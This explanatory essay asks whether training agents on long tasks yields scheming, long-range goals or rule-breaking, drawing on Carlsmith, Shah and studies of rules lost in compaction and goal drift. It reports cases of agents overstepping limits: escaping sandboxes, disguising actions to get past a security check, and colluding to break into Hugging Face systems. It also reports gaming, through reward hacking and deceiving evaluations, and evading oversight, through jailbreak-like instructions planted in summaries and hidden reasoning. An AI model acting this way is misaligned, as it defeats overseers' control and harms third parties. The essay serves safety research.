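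Carlsmith points out that the main argument against goals beyond the episode is just as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones, because no training can penalise a model for ignoring what happens trillions of years from now. He still thinks that longer episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks will be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it already has much of what a schemer would need. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model which cares about a whole year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, but admits that he can't justify it.

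### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, answered arguments of this kind in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, speaking for himself, not the company. He agreed that developers could easily train deception into a model by accident, and that this might even be likely. But he doesn't expect them to train over year-long trajectories, and thinks maybe they will do "reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most".

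He argues that, by default, the model would then learn to take every opportunity to hack its reward and get a high score at the end of the week. He considers this very different from having an ambitious goal that gives it reason to take over the world, which would need a significantly longer horizon. He concedes that deception learned on fairly short tasks might generalise to long ones: "I don't think we have an argument that rules it out." He therefore considers the danger plausible and worth significant effort to prevent, but he doesn't expect it to happen.

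The reply is a good one because it addresses the weak point in Cotra's argument. It has much less force against Apollo's argument, since an agent can take another team's computers for a month without any plans for the month after. The outcome Shah predicts is also worrying. An agent that cheats whenever cheating raises its score for the week has already failed the test of horizon scalability, even if it has no goals beyond that week.

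Shah's prediction is also a claim about how a model generalises. "Get a high score by Friday" and "keep my scores high for as long as possible" can earn identical rewards in week-long training, just as the two coin goals can. The rewards then favour neither goal, and which one the model learns depends on what a network learns most readily. Carlsmith considered whether the shorter limit might be simpler to learn, but couldn't see that five minutes is meaningfully simpler than a month. In Shah's favour, a model pursuing the longer-range goal loses reward whenever the two goals conflict during training. How much this helps depends on how often they conflict, and on whether the model has learned to hide its preference when they do.

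Shah considers the good behaviour of current models weak evidence and doesn't base his optimism on it, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose reasoning people can't follow, haven't fully arisen yet. He expects researchers to see many of these problems coming and make progress on them in advance, but accepts that their methods will have to work on the first systems capable of taking over.

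### What happens when episodes lengthen

Under Shah's argument, a scheme can earn a reward only if it succeeds within a limited time. How much safety this provides depends on what an agent could do in that time. Carlsmith notes that an agent that wants only the reward from a month-long episode would have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt produced reward within the month. For today's systems, a month is probably too short to take lasting control away from people. In Cotra's scenario, however, copies of Alex make decades' worth of innovations in months, so a month might be enough. The protection therefore weakens as agents become more capable, even if episodes don't get longer.

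A week of training may also cover a much longer period of simulated time. Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in simulated steps or tokens processed rather than by the calendar. A simulated shop can go through five years of trading in an afternoon, so an agent trained there gets its reward within hours for plans that span five simulated years. If the agent then runs a real shop, it might care about the next five years, or only about the next few thousand actions. Nobody can tell which from the length of the training run. A good simulator also removes the practical reason for expecting short episodes, which is that developers can't wait a year for each result.

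According to Apollo, developers used to train models on tasks short enough to fit in a single context, so reinforcement learning never directly rewarded planning beyond it. Apollo expects training on tasks that span several contexts to change this. An agent on such a task has to leave notes for its later self and protect its unfinished work, skills that are useful for any project, including scheming.

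### Long-range goals from short episodes

People can develop longer-range goals than evolution ever rewarded. Some try to influence the future a trillion years from now, but as Carlsmith observes, evolution has been running for only a few billion years and can't have selected anyone for effects that distant. Some of these people arrived at their goals by reflecting on a jumble of ordinary desires and deciding what they wanted, and a model might do something similar. But Carlsmith warns against treating this as strong evidence about AI, since many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

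Language models can also get long-range goals more directly, from the human text used in pre-training. That text describes many people with plans that last decades, as well as fictional machines that want to rule the world. Later training on short episodes could then give a model a long-range goal just by making it behave more like a character that already has one.

Shah himself raises a similar point. Two or three years ago, people wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to the text that models learn from. He says the prevailing opinion is now closer to the opposite, partly because a model might learn about the persona of a malicious AI and adopt it after poorly designed training or a badly chosen prompt. If that can happen, the length of the episodes doesn't limit how far ahead the model's goals reach. This seems a bigger problem for his argument than longer episodes do. But the same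 text contains far more characters with modest or kind aims, and rewarding a model for repairing code doesn't obviously favor the ambitious ones, though rewarding it for cheating might.

Developers may also teach long-range concerns on purpose. Carlsmith gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't go off for ten years. Developers train this refusal in short conversations, but they want the model to care about harm that happens long after the conversation ends. So a goal that reaches past the episode isn't bad in itself. But the refusal doesn't prove that the model has such a goal, since the model may only have learned to turn down a certain kind of request.

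The same method applies to business, where an assessor can reward an agent now for actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit. If the agent comes to care about profit itself, as Byrnes fears a MONA agent might, its goal will extend as far ahead as the assessor's predictions, even if the episodes are short. Carlsmith adds that predictions are noisier than results. An assessor may be able to tell that the agent's work will probably make the company succeed in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others, so agents with very different goals could get the same reward.

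### Would a cap on episode length help?

If long episodes make dangerous goals more likely, a developer could cap training episodes at, say, a week. Training would then give no extra reward for hoarding resources for a month or preparing a slow fraud. A cap is cruder than MONA because the model still has an incentive to set up rewards that come later in the same week, but it doesn't need an overseer who can judge every step.

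The developer would have to cap the time over which consequences can affect the reward. One of the basic safety measures that Cotra lists as already in use is retroactively lowering a reward when someone discovers misconduct. If the discovery comes six months after a one-hour task, the incentive covers six months. This helps deter misconduct, but it also rewards misconduct that stays hidden for that long.

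Some training algorithms create pressure to influence later episodes, even when no one intends it. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which each day was a separate episode, and an agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient agents learn to take the point. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action from the average reward it has brought so far, gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Agents that had been generous more often began the day with a gift, so the algorithm credited generosity with the gift. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best at the end can create a similar pressure, although Carlsmith expects it to be much weaker than that of ordinary training.

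Even an agent that cares only about its own episode may act as if it cared about other episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where selfish people can have reason to act generously because they don't know which position they will occupy. Suppose one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 10, and neither knows whether it is the giver or the receiver. If both reason alike, a policy of giving is worth an average of 4.5 points to each. In the same way, an agent that doesn't know whether it is still in training may find deception worthwhile, even if it has no long-range goal.

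The effect of a cap depends on where the developer sets it. If Shah is right that developers won't train for more than a month at a time, a one-month cap would change almost nothing. A one-day cap would rule out learning from the real results of longer projects, so the developer would have to rely more on predicted results. By Carlsmith's reasoning about noisy predictions, that could make it harder to tell which long-term goal the agent is learning, so a very strict cap might add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

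Carlsmith thinks that agents with short-range goals could still do a lot, including much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as looking for bugs, running short experiments and testing security. They could even help with long projects. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how. An agent that cares only about the immediate rating of its next suggestion could guide them to that goal, provided they can recognise a good next step. As with MONA, planning ahead would benefit the agent only by improving the rating of its current suggestion.

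This depends on whether the person can check each suggestion and whether the developer can produce an agent that cares only about the next rating. Carlsmith accepts that both conditions may fail, and that someone could fairly easily turn such an agent into one that pursues long-term goals of its own. Competition is also a problem, because companies want results that take a year. If training directly on long-term outcomes works better than training on a series of well-judged short steps, a developer that kept to the cap would fall behind one that didn't.

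## What happens to alignment in agents trained for long tasks

Developers already train agents for tasks that last hours or days, and some of these agents have ignored clear restrictions. Training on long tasks may have caused this by changing their weights, but a model may also behave worse after a long history even if its weights haven't changed.

A developer could separate the two effects by training one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long ones, with equal amounts of reinforcement learning, and testing both copies at both lengths. Suppose the agents broke a rule in these shares of the tests:

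| | Short tests | Long tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on short tasks | 1% | 6% |
| Trained on long tasks | 3% | 10% |

Long use would cause the increase along each row, and long training the increase down each column. No developer appears to have published such a comparison. Most of the evidence comes from case reports on models built for long tasks, where several things changed at once, or from controlled studies of long use, where the model's weights stayed the same.

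### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when staff began to use the model, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. It sometimes looked for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

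In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted them to a public GitHub page. It spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

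In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem, and when a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing. This is the sequence mentioned earlier, in which each step could look acceptable by itself. The model wrote openly, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was getting round the check, so the case is poor evidence of a secret long-range goal. It fits the argument about persistence much better, because the model treated the refusal as one more obstacle.

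OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

This last finding is the closest thing to direct public evidence about training for long runs, and it is encouraging because the training improved the model's conduct. But OpenAI published no rates and did not separate this change from the others. Better memory also can't fix every failure, because a model that describes a restriction while evading it hasn't forgotten it.

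OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Rating that case by its result seems too lenient, since the same decision could do real damage another time. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so part of the improvement may be chance.

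A blog post by thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for a model that gets around its restrictions whenever it can. The objection is fair, because the replays tested how well the safeguards catch misconduct, not whether the model had become less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access, but at the time of the report, access had been back for only several weeks.

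### Rules that fade in a long history

Without training a model, researchers can study how early instructions fade by giving the same model a short or long history. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 scenarios in which a user sets a task with a safety rule, such as cleaning an inbox but asking before deleting any email. The conversation moves on to other harmless topics, and later the user asks the agent to resume the task. The user repeats the rule at that point in half of the tests, and in the other half it appears only earlier in the conversation.

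The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

| | User repeats the rule | Rule only in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Together, the long history and the unrepeated rule raised violations twelvefold, though neither raised them alone. The researchers also used a stricter count, which includes a case only if the agent completed the same task safely when the user repeated the rule. By that count, the violation rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%) and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models.

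The figures are less convincing for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B. It broke the rule in 17.5% of long tests even when the user had just repeated it, so general unreliability may account for much of its 8.5% on the strict count. The "long" histories were only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, while the agents in Zhang's survey often process 100,000 or more. The study shows that models can start breaking rules surprisingly early, but it did not measure how much worse this gets over a week of work.

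Shen and colleagues also prove that if an agent always has at least some fixed chance of breaking the rule at its next opportunity, it will almost certainly break the rule over a long enough run. The 11.5% cannot be taken as that fixed chance because it is an average over different scenarios, and an agent might fail repeatedly in a few kinds of situation and never in the rest.

The remedy they tested stores the rules separately, puts the relevant ones back into the agent's context when a task resumes, and checks each action before it takes effect. With this remedy, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in the tests, and its rate of safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. For one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules without checking the actions reduced the strict rate from 27.8% to 3.7%. These models still tended to follow a rule once it was in their context, as one would expect if only the context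 had changed.

### Rules lost in summaries

When an agent's history outgrows its context, a model usually summarises the older part in a step engineers call compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow their rules after compaction. The rules in the nine tasks included a ban on emailing anyone outside the company and a $100 spending limit. After some ordinary work, the user asked for something the rule forbade, and a program checked the agent's action.

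Across seven models and 1,323 runs under various conditions, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full context. After the context was compacted once, agents broke the rule 30% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for the two worst models and 0% for the best. A separate model judged whether each summary had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it.

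Whether the agent broke the rule depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of trials (1 of 15) when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% (8 of 15) when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. These samples are small, but the other pairings showed a similar pattern. A safety test of only the acting model would therefore miss much of the risk.

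Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as the one on outside email, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they still follow them when the summary leaves them out, whereas a company's own rules exist only in the context. This suggests that alignment trained into the weights is more likely to survive compaction than restrictions a user adds later.

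Shorter summaries lose more rules. Chen found that 88% of summaries kept the rule with a 300-word limit, but only 23% did with a 15-word limit. Copying the rules back into the context after each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Compaction did not affect rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the software preserves.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in four other areas of work. Agents never crossed a boundary when the summary kept the original restrictions, but crossed one in 87% of cases when the summary omitted them. The researchers removed the restrictions on purpose, so the 87% doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries lose them.

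The two larger studies disagree about the role of length. Chen gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, saw no violations, and concluded that length alone didn't cause them. But Shen and colleagues found a strict violation rate of 8.9% for the newer GLM-5.2 in histories of about that length. The absence of violations by one model on a few tasks can't rule out an effect of length, so it is safer to assume that agents both overlook rules they can still read and lose rules that a summary omits.

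Recent corrections can fade, just as old rules can. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled 24 next actions from each of several versions of an agent's history. Goal changes and tool failures had a weaker or distorted effect on the next action once a summary had absorbed them. An owner who tells an agent to stop halfway through a project would therefore be wise to repeat the instruction after the next summary.

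A model can also put something harmful into a summary. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior* (2026), an unreleased research model inserted "jailbreak-like instructions" into the summaries that maintained its context on long tasks. People use instructions of this kind to make a model ignore its restrictions. Apollo had pointed out that training on tasks spanning several contexts would reward an agent for leaving useful notes to its later self. Such training could also reinforce the insertion of jailbreak-like instructions, but this case doesn't show that it did. OpenAI said that the six cases don't indicate that misbehaviour is frequent.

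### Keeping to the original goal

An agent can drift away from its task even if it remembers every rule. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the first. They measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens, a far longer history than in the GHOST study. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long time under pressure to change course, though some kept to their goal much better than others.

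Newer agents are better at keeping to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to this goal, even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Developers who hand a long project from a weaker model to a stronger one may therefore pass on the drift as well. A model's tendency to put its developer's instructions above a user's was also a poor predictor of whether it would drift, so testing for one doesn't replace testing for the other.

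Both papers study long use. They also suggest that drift isn't always bad, because scheming requires an agent to keep a goal for a long time. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents currently can't do this, which limits the risk from deception. Keeping a goal for longer would make an agent more reliable if the goal were good, but more dangerous if it were bad.

### Random mistakes or a consistent aim

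If long runs made agents pursue the wrong goal, the agents should fail in consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by having models attempt each question or task at least 30 times, in most of the experiments, and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose one coding agent always fails the same 10 of 100 tests, while another has a 10% chance of failing each test on any attempt. Both have an error of 10%. The first agent's incoherence is 0%, because it fails the same tests every time. For the second, the squared bias on each test is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its incoherence is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%.

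The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, a benchmark of software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, failures were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because hard questions also take longer, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question or task. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, although both groups did about equally well. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but seemed less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

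Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is weak evidence against the fear of long-range goals. But the study measured fixed models over attempts far shorter than a working week, so it doesn't show what goals models would learn from training on long tasks. Its tasks also had clear targets, whereas rewards for long tasks are especially hard to specify. The researchers say that where the training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models improve and make fewer other mistakes.

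Random failures can also do harm. The team found that averaging E answers to a question divides the variance by E, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

### What the Hugging Face investigation found

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their behavior looked coherent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work so that they could deceive it.

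Persistence played a large part. OpenAI described one of the models, an internal one, as highly persistent, and the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Fortune (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%, so a task in that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one.

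Forgetting the rules was probably not the main cause. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks, so a reminder would have told them little new.

The investigation also bears on Shah's argument that agents will learn to want only a high score at the end of the episode. Most of the agents' behaviour fits that argument, but some risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that wanted only its own score would seem to have no reason to do this. A less worrying explanation is that some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. Agents looking for a cheat that would work for everyone could also have gained from a habit of sharing, much like the agents in the earlier example who didn't know whether they would be the giver or the receiver.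 The behaviour is surprising, but it is weak evidence that the agents had goals beyond the episode.

The investigation could not establish whether long training caused any of this. It focused on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents during training. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because the records were so large. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, which is still not publicly known for this incident.

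*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the internal model was the main driver and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why the internal model was so much more persistent, which makes a difference in training more likely. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". This is close to the argument that long tasks reward an agent for getting round obstacles, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that shows this effect.

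In a later incident, on 20 September, a research model got past its network restrictions during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Training had evidently not removed the model's tendency to cross boundaries, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the length of the tasks had strengthened it.

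### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to misbehave. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misconduct at each step, it will misbehave in about 1% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 10,000-step tasks, even though its inclinations are the same in both. To show that training on long tasks made an agent worse, a researcher would have to compare misconduct rates per opportunity, not per task.

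A more capable agent can also succeed at things that a weaker one tries and fails to do. Earlier OpenAI models gave up on the forbidden GitHub submission partly because they never found a way to do it. If the new model was only better at finding a way, the difference was in capability rather than alignment. OpenAI's description suggests that both changed, since the earlier models were also less persistent, but OpenAI gives no figures that would separate the two.

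Models built for long tasks also tend to get more reinforcement learning, and some of that training takes place in flawed environments. Suppose a training task is impossible by mistake and the agent makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, and one cheats and passes. The average reward is 1/8, so with the GRPO algorithm described earlier the multipliers are

cheating attempt: 1 − 0.125 = 0.875

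each honest attempt: 0 − 0.125 = −0.125

Training makes the cheating more likely and every step of the honest attempts less likely. An agent could learn a lot about cheating from such tasks even if they took only ten minutes.

What an agent learns in training may also affect how it behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to hack its rewards in real coding environments began to misbehave in other ways. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so good conduct learned in short chats may not carry over to agents. The study concerns the effect of reward hacking, however, and doesn't show whether longer tasks would have made the problem worse.

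In its advice to other developers, OpenAI also puts much of the blame on rewarded cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI proposed guidelines on 29 September that tell developers to clean up flawed training tasks, avoid rewarding hacks and penalise models that try to exploit the training environment. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, though some can still slip through.

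However, flaws in an environment can be harder to detect when the task is longer. A person can often solve a ten-minute task to make sure it is possible, but checking a month-long task that way would take a month. In the Hugging Face case, METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a software flaw can be exploited. If longer tasks bring more undetected flaws, a developer deciding whether to train on them should count the resulting misconduct as a drawback of longer tasks, while a researcher studying the effect of length alone should exclude that misconduct from the comparison.

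The conditions of the July evaluation were also unusual. OpenAI says the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the evaluation asked them to break into software. Agents repairing a shop's database would have had less reason to try hacking. But Fortune reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had also tried to cheat in METR's tests, so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

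### Signs that alignment can hold

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that training on longer tasks does not always erode alignment from one generation of models to the next. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, according to the model's system card. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the pre-training text to the grading in reinforcement learning.

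This is evidence against the idea that alignment simply declines as agents take on longer tasks, because Astra can also do longer tasks than most earlier models. It is weak evidence that long training does no harm, since better grading may have outweighed any erosion of alignment. The scores are also in doubt. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and may be behaving well in order to pass. It adds that the model is much harder to monitor than its predecessors and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

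Good habits may also be harder to overwrite than the first route of erosion suggests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI supplemented a model's usual reinforcement learning with a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered problems including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking.

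Later fine-tuning on harmful examples eroded the new traits less than it eroded the ordinary model's behaviour. This is evidence that a developer can make good conduct more durable by rewarding it in varied situations. But the training used conversations, and fine-tuning on harmful examples differs from months of reward for finishing long projects. Nobody has shown that the traits would survive that kind of training.

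OpenAI announced in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Outsiders will see much more clearly what long-task training does if OpenAI tests the same model on both short and long tasks before and after each stage, and publishes the results.
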